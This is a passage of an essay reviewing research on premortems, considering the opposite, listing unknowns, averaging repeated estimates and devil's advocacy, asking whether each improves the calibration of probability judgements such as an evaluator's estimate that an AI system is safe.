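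The premortem also led people to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a magnified attribution bias. It may be one, but classifying a reason as external doesn't show that it is wrong. If a basketball prediction fails because a star player gets injured, the person who made it really was unlucky. The charge of bias is easier to accept for health goals.

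An evaluator who shares this tendency will fill her list with malicious users and unexpected updates and leave out her own mistakes, such as misreading the test report. Those mistakes are among the more likely reasons for a wrong estimate, and a premortem may be a poor way to find them. A developer examining his own safety case would have an even stronger motive to blame the users.

Gandhi and colleagues found that people who had just explained why their prediction failed were less sure of it, but were no more likely than others to act to improve their results.

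### Better reasons and better plans

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, came closest to checking reasons against reality. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then received the same scenario, a plan to upgrade a torpedo whose existing fuse set it off on contact by adding a proximity fuse, which would set it off near the target. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

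A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility and each recommended change for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both scales. The scenario came from a real case, so the panel could also look for risks that had surprised the original planners. Gallop and colleagues call these black swans, meaning potentially catastrophic risks that are hard to predict.

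The premortem teams identified more quality risks than the brainstorming teams, recommended more effective changes and were more successful at identifying the black swans. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the study, summarises the result as the premortem beating brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

This is better evidence than a count of reasons, because a team could not score well by writing down anything that came to mind. The participants also knew the subject. The black swans are the most interesting part because, for these, the researchers knew something about the true answer. In terms of the earlier calculation, the premortem seems to have raised the chance of finding a serious flaw when the plan has one.

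The calculation also needs the chance of finding a serious objection when the plan is sound. The torpedo scenario can't provide this because it had only one plan, which was flawed. A team that objected to everything would have found the black swans too. The plausibility scores offer some protection against this, but they measure what experts find believable, and black swans are by definition risks that experts failed to foresee. Gallop and colleagues could have given some teams the plan for an upgrade that went smoothly and counted how many catastrophes they predicted.

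Requiring risks to be creative suits a study of black swans better than it suits an evaluator's work. A risk that scored 90 for plausibility and 50 for creativity would not have counted as a quality risk, but someone assessing a torpedo should still write down a dull risk such as the fuse getting wet.

Brainstorming may also be a weak comparison. In Klein's premortem, unlike in brainstorming, people assume that the plan has failed and write alone before they speak. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that people brainstorming in groups produce fewer unique ideas than people brainstorming alone. If the premortem teams in the torpedo study began by writing alone, as Klein recommends, some or all of their advantage may have come from that. The useful advice would then be to let people think alone before a meeting, without asking them to imagine that the plan has failed. Although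 101 people took part, they worked in teams, so the study compared only between 17 and 25 lists of risks.

*Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment that tested whether teams perform better after a premortem. In small teams, 48 Army cadets from Michigan Tech's officer training corps worked on six unfamiliar field challenges. (A later account puts the number of cadets at 52.) Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, and were less prone to fixate on one approach. They took no longer overall.

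An observer can count errors on a course, so these results do not depend on anyone's opinion of a list. Each team was also compared with itself, so differences in ability between cadets cannot explain the premortem's advantage. However, the sample was small, and the cadets knew which method they were using and may have tried harder with the new one. Even so, these results are probably the best reason to hold a premortem before carrying out a plan.

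The cadets' result is a weaker reason for an evaluator to trust her revised estimate, because the cadets could act on the flaws they thought of. If a team imagined that a rope would slip and tied a better knot, the premortem was useful even if the original knot would have held, since the precaution took a few seconds. A method that produces many false alarms can therefore still improve performance when people can take precautions. An evaluator who imagines the rope slipping can only lower her estimate, which makes it worse if the original knot would have held.

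### No calibration scores

Some of the researchers asked people how confident they were and others had real outcomes, but none reported a calibration score, a Brier score or any other comparison of stated probabilities with how often the events happened.

| Study | Outcome measured | Could anyone check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, Russo and Pennington | More reasons | Nobody assessed whether the reasons were right |
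| EFCOG | More reasons | In principle, by following the projects; EFCOG counted registered risks |
| Bettin and colleagues | More reasons | No, the team was still designing the system |
| Veinott and colleagues | Less confidence | No, students were judging a plan on paper |
| Keysor and colleagues | Less confidence | No, the email and the plan were imaginary |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Less confidence, kinds of reason, action taken | Yes for sports and anagrams, but the results concern confidence |
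| Gallop and colleagues | More and better reasons, better plans | Partly, from one historical case |
| *Premortem light* | Better decisions, seen in plans and errors | Yes, on the course, but the results include no probabilities |

A few hundred systems could be enough for the missing experiment. In the earlier example, the evaluator cut her probability that a system is safe from 90% to 75%. If 75% is right, three systems in four are safe. The cut worsens her Brier score by 0.0525 for each safe system and improves it by 0.2475 for each one that causes harm, so the average improvement is 0.0225. The improvement has a standard deviation of about 0.13 across systems, so its average over $n$ systems has a standard error of $0.13/\sqrt{n}$. The expected improvement reaches two standard errors at about 133 systems. A researcher who wanted to be fairly sure of detecting it would need about twice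 as many.

The 937 people in Gandhi and colleagues' basketball study were all predicting the same playoffs. When a favourite loses, everyone who backed it is wrong together, so hundreds of forecasts of the same few games contain only a few games' worth of information about calibration. A researcher would need many different events as well as many people to measure calibration.

She would also have to keep the plan fixed, so that people's estimates before and after the premortem were about the same thing. Quiz questions avoid both problems, because there are hundreds to choose from and thinking about why you might be wrong doesn't change the correct answer.

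## Does arguing against one's own answer improve calibration?

Researchers have measured how consider-the-opposite affects calibration far better than they have measured the effects of premortems or devil's advocacy. In quiz experiments by Koriat and colleagues, calibration appeared to improve more when people listed every reason they could think of than when they listed only one.

### Reasons for and against

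In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions under ordinary instructions. They then answered ten more of about the same difficulty, filling in the table of reasons for and against each answer before they chose, which took about three minutes per question. Their overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, and their Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. The calibration term fell from 0.022 to 0.005, so the typical gap between a stated probability and the observed frequency shrank from about 15 points to about 7. Koriat and colleagues called this one of the best calibration results they had observed, although people were still overconfident when they said 90% or 100%.

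When people wrote down objections, the proportion of right answers rose by 4.0 points, from 62.9% to 66.9%, and their mean confidence fell by 2.3 points, from 72.0% to 69.7%. Nearly two thirds of the fall in overconfidence therefore came from people getting more questions right. Some presumably noticed, while filling in the table, that they had been about to pick the wrong answer.

We can check how much a mere loss of confidence would have achieved. If people subtract the same amount $d$ from every probability they state, and their answers stay the same, then

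$$\text{new Brier} = \text{old Brier} - 2d \times \text{overconfidence} + d^2$$

The best uniform cut in confidence equals the overconfidence, which is 9.1 points here, and would have improved the score from 0.246 to 0.238. Listing reasons improved it to 0.209, so the best uniform cut would have achieved less than a quarter of that gain. People would have scored 0.221, which is worse than 0.209, by stating 66.9% for every answer, so varying their confidence now improved their score.

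The source of the extra gain is somewhat uncertain. The improvements in the Brier score and the calibration term were statistically significant, but the rises in right answers and in resolution (from 0.009 to 0.018) were not.

Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so people might have improved through practice. A second experiment makes this unlikely. Koriat and colleagues compared successive sets of ten questions answered under the same kind of instructions and found no trend. The calibration terms for the three ordinary sets were 0.014, 0.017 and 0.014. One group in that experiment answered a block of ordinary questions, then had to write a reason supporting each answer in the next block, and hardly improved. This counts against the idea that people did better only because they were working harder.

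The first experiment is the best evidence that the evaluator could improve her 90% estimate by arguing against it, because the quiz-takers improved without feedback on their estimates and she would get none either. But many of the quiz-takers probably half-knew the answers. Someone who vaguely remembers a painting of Romans and Sabines can settle the question by recalling it while filling in a table. The evaluator may have no such memory of how her system behaves in real use.

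### One reason against

In their second experiment, Koriat and colleagues tried a quicker method than the three-minute two-by-two table, which few people will fill in every time they state a probability. Two hundred people answered 30 ordinary questions and then 30 more, for which they chose an answer, wrote reasons and stated a probability. One group wrote a reason supporting their choice, another wrote a reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each.

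In the group that wrote a contradicting reason, the calibration term fell from 0.015 to 0.009. The drop was statistically significant, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank only from about 12 points to about 9. Overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2, which was not significant. Koriat and colleagues did not report Brier scores or resolution for this experiment, so we can't check whether writing a single reason helped more than a uniform cut in confidence would have.

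Those figures leave out 11 of the group's 66 members, who had written only or mostly supporting reasons. Dropping them makes sense for measuring how a contradicting reason affects someone who thinks of one, but they should count when deciding whether to give reviewers this instruction, because some reviewers will fail to follow it too. Koriat and colleagues say that the improvement in calibration remained significant with the 11 included. Still, one person in six was unable or unwilling to argue against their own answers to trivia questions, where they had very little at stake.

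The people who wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason did not improve significantly. Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing the supporting reason made the exercise less effective, because this group's contradicting reasons were often just qualifications of the supporting ones. They may be right, but the group's calibration term fell from 0.012 to 0.006, the same fall as in the group that wrote only a contradicting reason. Only the latter group's fall was statistically significant, which is poor evidence that the two instructions differ. Better evidence comes from another 44 people, whose calibration did not improve when they wrote a reason for each answer before choosing.

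It is also unclear how the contradicting reasons worked, because in the first experiment people's confidence in an answer did not depend on how strong their reasons against it were. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the request for contradicting reasons itself lowers confidence in all answers, and that people still rely on their supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surer of.

### Asking people to be fair

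Telling reviewers to be objective may help less than asking them to consider the opposite. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. It worked whether the researchers asked for it outright or used materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

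People often cite this work alongside that of Koriat and colleagues, but it did not measure calibration. Someone can judge studies that support her view by the same standards as studies that oppose it and still be overconfident, giving a 90% probability to things that happen 70% of the time. For the evaluator, "read the safety case with an open mind" is probably a weaker instruction than "suppose these tests had come out the other way, and ask whether you would still trust them".

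Arguing against a number also reduces anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number seen beforehand. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a number they had been given were less affected by it. If the developer's safety case gives a 99% chance of a harmless year, the evaluator could write down why 99% might be wrong before she makes her own estimate. This should make her estimate depend less on the developer's, which is an improvement only if the developer's figure was misleading.

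### Listing what one does not know

The consider-the-opposite technique requires looking for evidence against one's own answer, and when evidence is sparse there may not be any. The evaluator has twelve passes and no failures, so if she searches her results for signs of danger, she will find none and may feel reassured.

In *Known unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) propose asking people to list what they don't know instead. They argue that people are overconfident partly because they neglect these unknowns, so listing them should help. They draw on Griffin and Tversky's (1992) distinction between the strength of evidence, meaning how far it favours one side, and its weight, meaning how reliable it is. People attend mostly to strength. Twelve passes out of twelve is as one-sided as evidence can be, but it has little weight if nobody knows whether the tests resemble real use.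 Listing unknowns would lead the evaluator to consider that doubt without requiring her to find evidence of harm.

An unknown can turn out either way, so thinking about unknowns should make people's estimates less extreme. An evaluator who says 90% should move down, and one who says 10% should move up. In a premortem, however, both would explain a failure, so both would probably move down.

In their first study, Walters and colleagues had 134 students answer ten two-choice questions and list the reasons for their confidence on three of them. The students then rated each reason from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). Each extra point in a student's average rating was associated with 3.1 percentage points less confidence and 3.8 points less overconfidence. How far a student's reasons favoured the chosen answer predicted confidence only weakly and did not predict overconfidence.

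This was only a correlation, and students who already felt unsure may have been more inclined to write "I don't know". Walters and colleagues also compared each student's answers with one another. Students were less confident on the questions for which they listed more unknowns, but they were more often right on them. Someone who is less sure of the answers she is more likely to get right has poor resolution, even if her average confidence roughly matches her accuracy. Everyone listed reasons for the same three questions, so one unusual question could have produced this result.

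The other two studies were proper experiments, and they retested consider-the-opposite more than thirty years after the original. In Study 2, 254 students answered eight questions with four possible answers each, such as which of four cars has the largest engine. Some wrote two reasons in favour of answers they had rejected. Others wrote two things they didn't know that would have helped, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is". The rest answered under ordinary instructions.

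In *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*, Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues cite researchers who argue that quiz-takers look overconfident because of how experimenters select the questions. A question like "Is the capital of Australia Canberra or Sydney?" catches out many people who would do well on most questions about capitals. If a quiz is full of such questions, anything that lowers confidence will look like an improvement. For Study 3, Walters and colleagues therefore drew questions at random from a database of 778,169 questions on nine subjects. They had 250 people answer ten under ordinary instructions, then ten more while listing either reasons for the other answer or unknowns. Under ordinary instructions, people were still overconfident, but only by about 5 points.

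| Experiment and exercise | Mean confidence (%) | Answers right (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat and colleagues, 1: all reasons for and against | 72.0 → 69.7 | 62.9 → 66.9 | 9.1 → 2.8 |
| Koriat and colleagues, 2: one supporting reason | 72.2 → 71.6 | 62.4 → 62.2 | 9.8 → 9.4 |
| Koriat and colleagues, 2: one contradicting reason | 71.3 → 70.4 | 63.8 → 65.3 | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| Koriat and colleagues, 2: one of each | 71.2 → 70.3 | 64.5 → 64.6 | 6.7 → 5.7 |
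| Walters and colleagues, 2: reasons for other answers | 61.1 → 61.4 | 37.6 → 44.2 | 23.5 → 17.2 |
| Walters and colleagues, 2: unknowns | 61.1 → 56.8 | 37.6 → 41.3 | 23.5 → 15.5 |
| Walters and colleagues, 3: reasons for the other answer | 68.0 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 62.6 | 4.5 → 3.4 |
| Walters and colleagues, 3: unknowns | 67.8 → 62.8 | 62.3 → 62.0 | 5.5 → 0.8 |

Each arrow runs from ordinary instructions to the exercise. In Study 2 by Walters and colleagues, the two figures come from different people.

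The replication of the consider-the-opposite effect was partial at best. In Study 2, the technique did not change confidence, but people got significantly more answers right, and the fall in overconfidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). In Study 3, it lowered confidence slightly but did not change the number of right answers or significantly reduce overconfidence. Neither study included the full table of reasons, which had produced the large improvement in 1980.

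Walters and colleagues expected more right answers in Study 2 because they thought that people who search for evidence against their answer sometimes realise it is stronger and switch answers. They cite the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues as a precedent, but they report that 69.7% of its answers were right. That figure was the mean confidence, and only 66.9% of answers were right, so the precedent is weaker than they suggest.

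Listing unknowns significantly reduced overconfidence in both studies. It had a larger effect than considering the alternative, with reductions of 8.0 points against 6.3 in Study 2 and 4.7 against 1.1 in Study 3, so Walters and colleagues describe it as the more effective technique. But when they compared the two exercises directly, the difference in overconfidence was not significant in either study (p = 0.16 in Study 3). There is stronger evidence that listing unknowns lowers *confidence* more, with p = 0.052 in Study 2 and p = 0.01 in Study 3. Listing unknowns is probably the better technique, but the evidence for this is not strong.

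### Did confidence fall in the right places?

Walters and colleagues used the nine subjects in Study 3 to test whether listing unknowns lowers confidence mainly where it is too high. People were normally overconfident on four subjects, such as the calories in food, and well calibrated or underconfident on the other five, such as the populations of American states. The researchers split the data when sorting the subjects, because otherwise a subject on which people had just been unlucky could be classed as overconfident and then appear to improve by itself.

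On subjects where people were overconfident, listing unknowns cut their overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the others, underconfidence rose from 2.6 points to 3.9, a change too small to distinguish from zero. These results are consistent with a selective correction, in which listing unknowns lowers people's confidence only when they have important unknowns to list.

The case for selectivity depends on the difference between those two changes, which was 7.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 14.8, p = 0.063) and is barely compatible with a uniform effect. For the well-calibrated subjects alone, the interval runs from a four-point rise in overconfidence to a six-point fall, so modest harm is also possible. Overconfidence also depends on how many questions people get right, so it could fall further on some subjects without confidence falling further. Walters and colleagues conclude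 that when there are few unknowns, considering them "will not impact calibration", but a marginal result is too weak to support that claim.

Calibration training, a related method, can overcorrect. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, describes a 2024 study in which Kelly and Mandel gave intelligence analysts this training. It helped the overconfident analysts, but on some tasks it made the underconfident ones even more underconfident.

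An evaluator who lists unknowns also has a problem that quiz-takers don't, because her question has no fixed list of answers. Walters and colleagues predict that people who dwell on unknowns will move towards the probability they would give if they knew nothing, which is 1/*n* when there are *n* possible answers, or 50% for a two-choice question. If the evaluator thinks of the year as either safe or harmful, knowing nothing would mean giving a safe year 50%. If she thinks of it as safe or harmful in one of seven ways, a safe year is one of eight equally likely possibilities and gets 12.5%. As with the unpacking effect in support theory, her answer would depend on how she had divided up the possibilities. She might learn from listing unknowns that 90% is too confident, but not how far to lower it.

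People also have to recognise what information they are missing. Walters and colleagues use the example of judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons in 2003. An analyst who knows that such weapons need enriched uranium can be prompted to notice that she doesn't know whether Iraq has any, but someone who has never heard of enrichment cannot list it as an unknown. Walters and colleagues therefore expect listing unknowns to work only for people with enough expertise, although they did not test this.

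### Making a second estimate and averaging

All these exercises replace the original probability with a revised one. In dialectical bootstrapping, by contrast, people make an estimate, assume it is wrong, think about why, make a second estimate on that basis and average the two.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested arguing against one's own answer with 101 students in Basel, who guessed the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of them then assumed that each guess was wrong, asked themselves which of their assumptions could have been mistaken and whether the guess was too high or too low, and guessed again. The others guessed again without doing this.

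Averaging two guesses can improve on the first even when the second is worse. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and someone guesses 1820, then 1750. The first guess is off by 20 years and the second by 50, but their average, 1785, is off by only 15. In this example, any second guess between 1740 and 1820 makes the average more accurate than the first guess alone, so the second guess can be almost three times as far off as the first if it errs in the other direction.

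Herzog and Hertwig found that averaging students' two guesses reduced error by 4.1% relative to the first guess for those who had argued against themselves, but by only 0.3% for those who had simply guessed again. Of the 50 students who argued against themselves, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found that the advantage depended on how Herzog and Hertwig had calculated it. Herzog and Hertwig had measured the improvement on each question and then taken each student's median. Students who simply guessed again gave the same date 20% of the time, while those told to assume they were wrong almost never did. Each repeated date counted as zero improvement. Because these zeros fell between the losses and the gains, the median was zero for 29 of the 51 students who simply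 guessed again, even if their gains were larger than their losses.

White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, the typical error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years to about 126, so arguing against oneself added no benefit.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, conceded that the advantage of their instructions depends on the measure. They defended their own measure by arguing that people are reluctant to change their minds and that the exercise is meant to overcome this. The instructions did get people to change their answers, but the typical error fell just as far without them. Someone who wants smaller errors has little reason to care how often she changes her answer. Both sides agree on one part of the original finding, that averaging two guesses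 by the same person helps.

Averaging helps more when the two guesses have different errors. Herzog (2014) describes an experiment in which Stroop had people rank weights that looked identical. Because nobody could remember their earlier rankings, averaging many rankings by one person worked as well as averaging rankings by different people. An evaluator could imitate this by making a second estimate a few weeks later without looking at the first.

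The argument about guesses on either side of the truth doesn't carry over directly from dates to probabilities. A system either causes serious harm or it doesn't, so the outcome is 0 or 1, and estimates of 90% and 75% are either both too high or both too low. Litvinova and colleagues therefore studied confidence judgements separately. In simulations, averaging two judgements by the same person consistently improved them. Choosing the more confident of the two was riskier, and beat averaging only when people got at least 60% of the questions right. In three sets of real data, averaging worked better.

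For the evaluator, averaging her estimates of 90% and 75% to get 82.5% would be a cautious way to use a premortem she doesn't fully trust. Switching from 90% to 75% would improve her expected Brier score by 0.0225 if the true rate of safe years is 75%, and worsen it by the same amount if the true rate is 90%. Averaging would improve it by 0.0169 in the first case, which is three quarters of the gain from switching, and worsen it by 0.0056 in the second, which is a quarter of the loss.

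A forecaster might improve her estimate more by asking someone else than by arguing against her own answer. When Herzog and Hertwig averaged each student's first guess with that of another student chosen at random, the error fell by 7.1%, although the other student had not argued against any answer.

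## Does an appointed devil's advocate improve a group's judgement?

Averaging two students' guesses helped because the second student had made different mistakes from the first. A devil's advocate is also a second person, but one who is told which side to argue. If the evaluator appoints a colleague to attack the safety case instead of asking what he thinks of it, she hears the best attack he can think of and may never learn his opinion. The attack could still improve her group's judgement by raising facts and doubts that nobody would otherwise have mentioned.

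### Experiments with management groups

Many experiments on devil's advocacy come from research on business strategy, and they often compare it with consensus, in which a group talks until its members agree on a plan. According to Schweiger and Sandberg, earlier studies had found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. Their own data suggested that this was because groups using either form of structured argument produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members had produced on average as individuals, whereas consensus groups did not.

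However, the average member's score is a low standard. If four people's individual plans score 40, 50, 60 and 90, a group plan that scores 65 beats their average of 60, but the group would have done better to adopt the plan that scored 90.

Researchers disagreed about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry worked better, so Schwenk (1989) pooled the studies in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk write that past research found groups perform better with either method than with approaches that rely on experts and involve no conflict. But when Chanin and Simko ran their business simulation with students and with experienced managers, dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants were also more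 satisfied with it, which contradicted earlier experiments. The ranking may therefore depend on how researchers define a good decision.

These experiments scored the quality of plans and assumptions, not probabilities. Suppose a group reviewing the evaluator's system lists "real users will behave like the simulated ones" as an assumption that the safety case depends on. A judge would rightly give the group credit for noticing this, but its score for assumptions would be the same whether it put the probability of a safe year at 50% or 99%.

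### Role-played and genuine disagreement

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, has long argued that people respond differently to an assigned critic than to someone who really disagrees with them. She describes two experiments on this in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands ranging from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000.

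The researchers had written all the messages that each participant saw from the other three group members. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third agreed in some groups and argued for high compensation in others. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, and others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter made the same arguments in both cases.

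Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position. If the evaluator's group reacted the same way, appointing a critic could leave its members more convinced that the system was safe.

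The experiment doesn't show which participants judged the case better, because the case had no correct award to compare theirs with. Someone whose first position was right may not need to give equal thought to both sides. Nemeth says dissent makes people think more widely even when the dissenter is wrong, which is useful to a group looking for ideas.

People also have a good reason to discount an appointed critic. A colleague who speaks freely and has some ability to tell sound claims from unsound ones will object more often to the unsound ones, so the fact that he objects is itself evidence against a claim. An appointed advocate objects to every claim, so the fact that he objects has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the group can learn only from the content of his objections.

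If that were the whole explanation, knowing that the advocate believes the argument should help. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in the other experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member secretly worked for the researchers and typed the same scripted dissenting comments in every group that had a dissenter. Some groups thought she was speaking for herself. The others knew that she was playing devil's advocate. Some of these learned that she agreed with what she was arguing, some learned that she disagreed with it, and some learned nothing about her real view.

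Participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Nemeth reports that those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. Participants' beliefs about the devil's advocate's real view made no significant difference. Even an advocate known to believe her arguments was less effective than the sincere dissenter, although both typed the same words.

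Nemeth suggests that a role-player doesn't show the courage of someone who disagrees openly, and that people see no point in trying to change a role-player's mind. The group may also learn less from a devil's advocate's persistence, because she is only following instructions, whereas someone who chooses to hold out for eight rounds is probably very sure of her view. But the experiment measured ideas, and a group that thinks of more solutions to a management problem may be no better at estimating whether any of them will work.

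A group's view of the evidence also depends on what information it seeks. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested whether disagreement stops groups from seeking mainly information that supports the option they already prefer. They divided 201 employees and managers into 67 groups of three. In some groups, all three members had favoured the same option beforehand, while in others one member had disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy.

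Real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to prevent one-sided searches for information. Confidence helped to explain the result, presumably because people who faced disagreement felt less sure and so looked at more of the opposing information. If so, lower confidence would be useful even if it was no more accurate, because it would lead the group to better evidence. For example, a reviewing group with doubts might ask for a trial with real users rather than another thousand simulated tests. But the experiment had only about 17 groups in each of its four conditions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from devil's advocacy.

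An experiment also provides evidence that real disagreement leads groups to the right answer more often. It used a hidden profile, a task in which group members must pool what they know to find the best option. Suppose three reviewers have all seen the twelve passes, and each also knows of a different problem unknown to the others. Each favours approval because they know of only one problem and all twelve passes. If they shared the three problems, they would refuse.

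Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave such a task to 135 groups of three, a hiring decision with four options. Groups whose members had disagreed before the discussion chose correctly more often. The researchers knew the right answer, so they could measure decision quality without asking judges to rate a plan. But they measured choices, and a group can choose correctly while being far too sure of its choice.

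### When nobody disagrees

A manager can appoint a devil's advocate but can't order someone to disagree sincerely. If all three reviewers find a safety case convincing, the group has no genuine dissenter, so the fair comparison is between an appointed critic and no critic.

They could look for a dissenter elsewhere. Nemeth gives the example of the Catholic Church, which abolished the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects the argument still led to better scrutiny of the evidence, but nobody can check what the Church would have done without him.

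An assigned role may also protect someone who already has doubts. A junior reviewer who is reluctant to tell her manager that the tests were too easy can say so as devil's advocate, and he may think she is only doing her job. Other people may then find it easier to speak up. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview for Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that even one mistaken challenger frees other people to think for themselves. She is describing real dissenters, but an appointed one might have some of the same effect.

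Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied how an appointed devil's advocate works alongside real disagreement in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009). Escalation of commitment means persisting with a losing course of action or putting more into it. People first decided individually how to divide money between two options, then made a series of decisions in groups of three. Escalation fell in groups that used a devil's advocate and whose members had also started with different preferences.

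Perhaps the role gave people in those groups an accepted way to press doubts they already had. If so, that is a reason to appoint a devil's advocate even when someone in the group already disagrees, and to give that person the job. But less escalation isn't always better, because a project that has lost money may still be worth finishing.

The role doesn't fully protect people. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that devil's advocates can feel that their self-esteem and place in the group are threatened. They may also argue badly for a view they don't hold.

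### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts, like the evaluator, often have to estimate probabilities from thin evidence. After the attacks of September 11 and the invasion of Iraq, the United States required its analysts to use set procedures for working through evidence, called structured analytic techniques, which include devil's advocacy. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, say that hardly anyone had tested whether these techniques worked, and they cite several earlier reviews that made the same complaint. Agencies had adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible and seemed better than nothing.

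Mandel and colleagues tested one of the best-known structured analytic techniques, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst using ACH draws up a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent. She then adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

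Like a devil's advocate, ACH directs attention to evidence against a conclusion, but it does this for every hypothesis at once. Its scoring ignores evidence in favour. If four of five pieces of evidence strongly support a hypothesis and the fifth strongly contradicts it, the hypothesis scores −2 and ranks below a rival with only one weak piece of evidence for it and one weak piece against it.

The evaluator's twelve passes would also be excluded, because they are consistent with both a safe system and a harmful one. Yet if a safe system has a 95% chance of passing all twelve tests and a harmful one has a 50% chance, the passes have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of safety. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the system is safe should move to about 66%.

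Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British analysts a problem whose answer could be calculated. A man came from one of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a fictional region's population. The analysts learned twelve facts about him, such as which languages he spoke. For each fact, they also learned what percentage of each tribe shared that characteristic. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Half the analysts had just completed ACH training and had to use the technique, while the others could work however they liked and received the training later.

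Mandel and colleagues used Bayes' rule, treating the twelve facts as independent within each tribe, to calculate the correct probabilities as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The analysts using ACH missed these by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 points for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so it is weak evidence that ACH did harm, but there was no sign of the improvement its supporters expected. ACH also did not help analysts rank the tribes correctly.

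ACH did make analysts much better at judging how useful each fact was for identifying the man's tribe. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. But the ACH users who rated the facts best were hardly more accurate about the tribes than other ACH users. A reviewing group could likewise identify the most important evidence in a safety case and still fail to turn it into a good probability.

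Much of the error came from the unpacking effect. The man could belong to only one tribe, but the four probabilities totalled 177% on average with ACH and 154% without it. When Mandel and colleagues asked only whether he came from one of the two friendly tribes or one of the two hostile ones, the totals were close to 100%.

Two simple calculations helped much more than ACH. In the first, called coherentisation, Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them total 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each loses five points. The adjustment cut the average error from 23 points to 15. They then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining the answers of just two or three analysts.

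Those reductions look less impressive compared with very simple answers. The last column shows the average distance from the correct probabilities. The errors for answering 25% each and for answering with the population shares follow directly from the numbers in the problem.

| Answer | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random numbers from 0% to 100% | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
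| Analysts working as they liked | 21 |
| Individual analysts, adjusted to total 100% | 15 |
| 25% for each tribe | 13.5 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |
| Average of all 50 analysts, after adjustment | 9 |

An analyst who ignored all twelve facts and copied out the population shares would have done far better than the typical analyst, and about as well as all 50 combined. Averaging helped partly by pulling extreme answers towards the middle, since averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging more analysts also brought the four tribes closer to the correct order, which did not happen with random numbers, so the analysts' answers must have contained some information.

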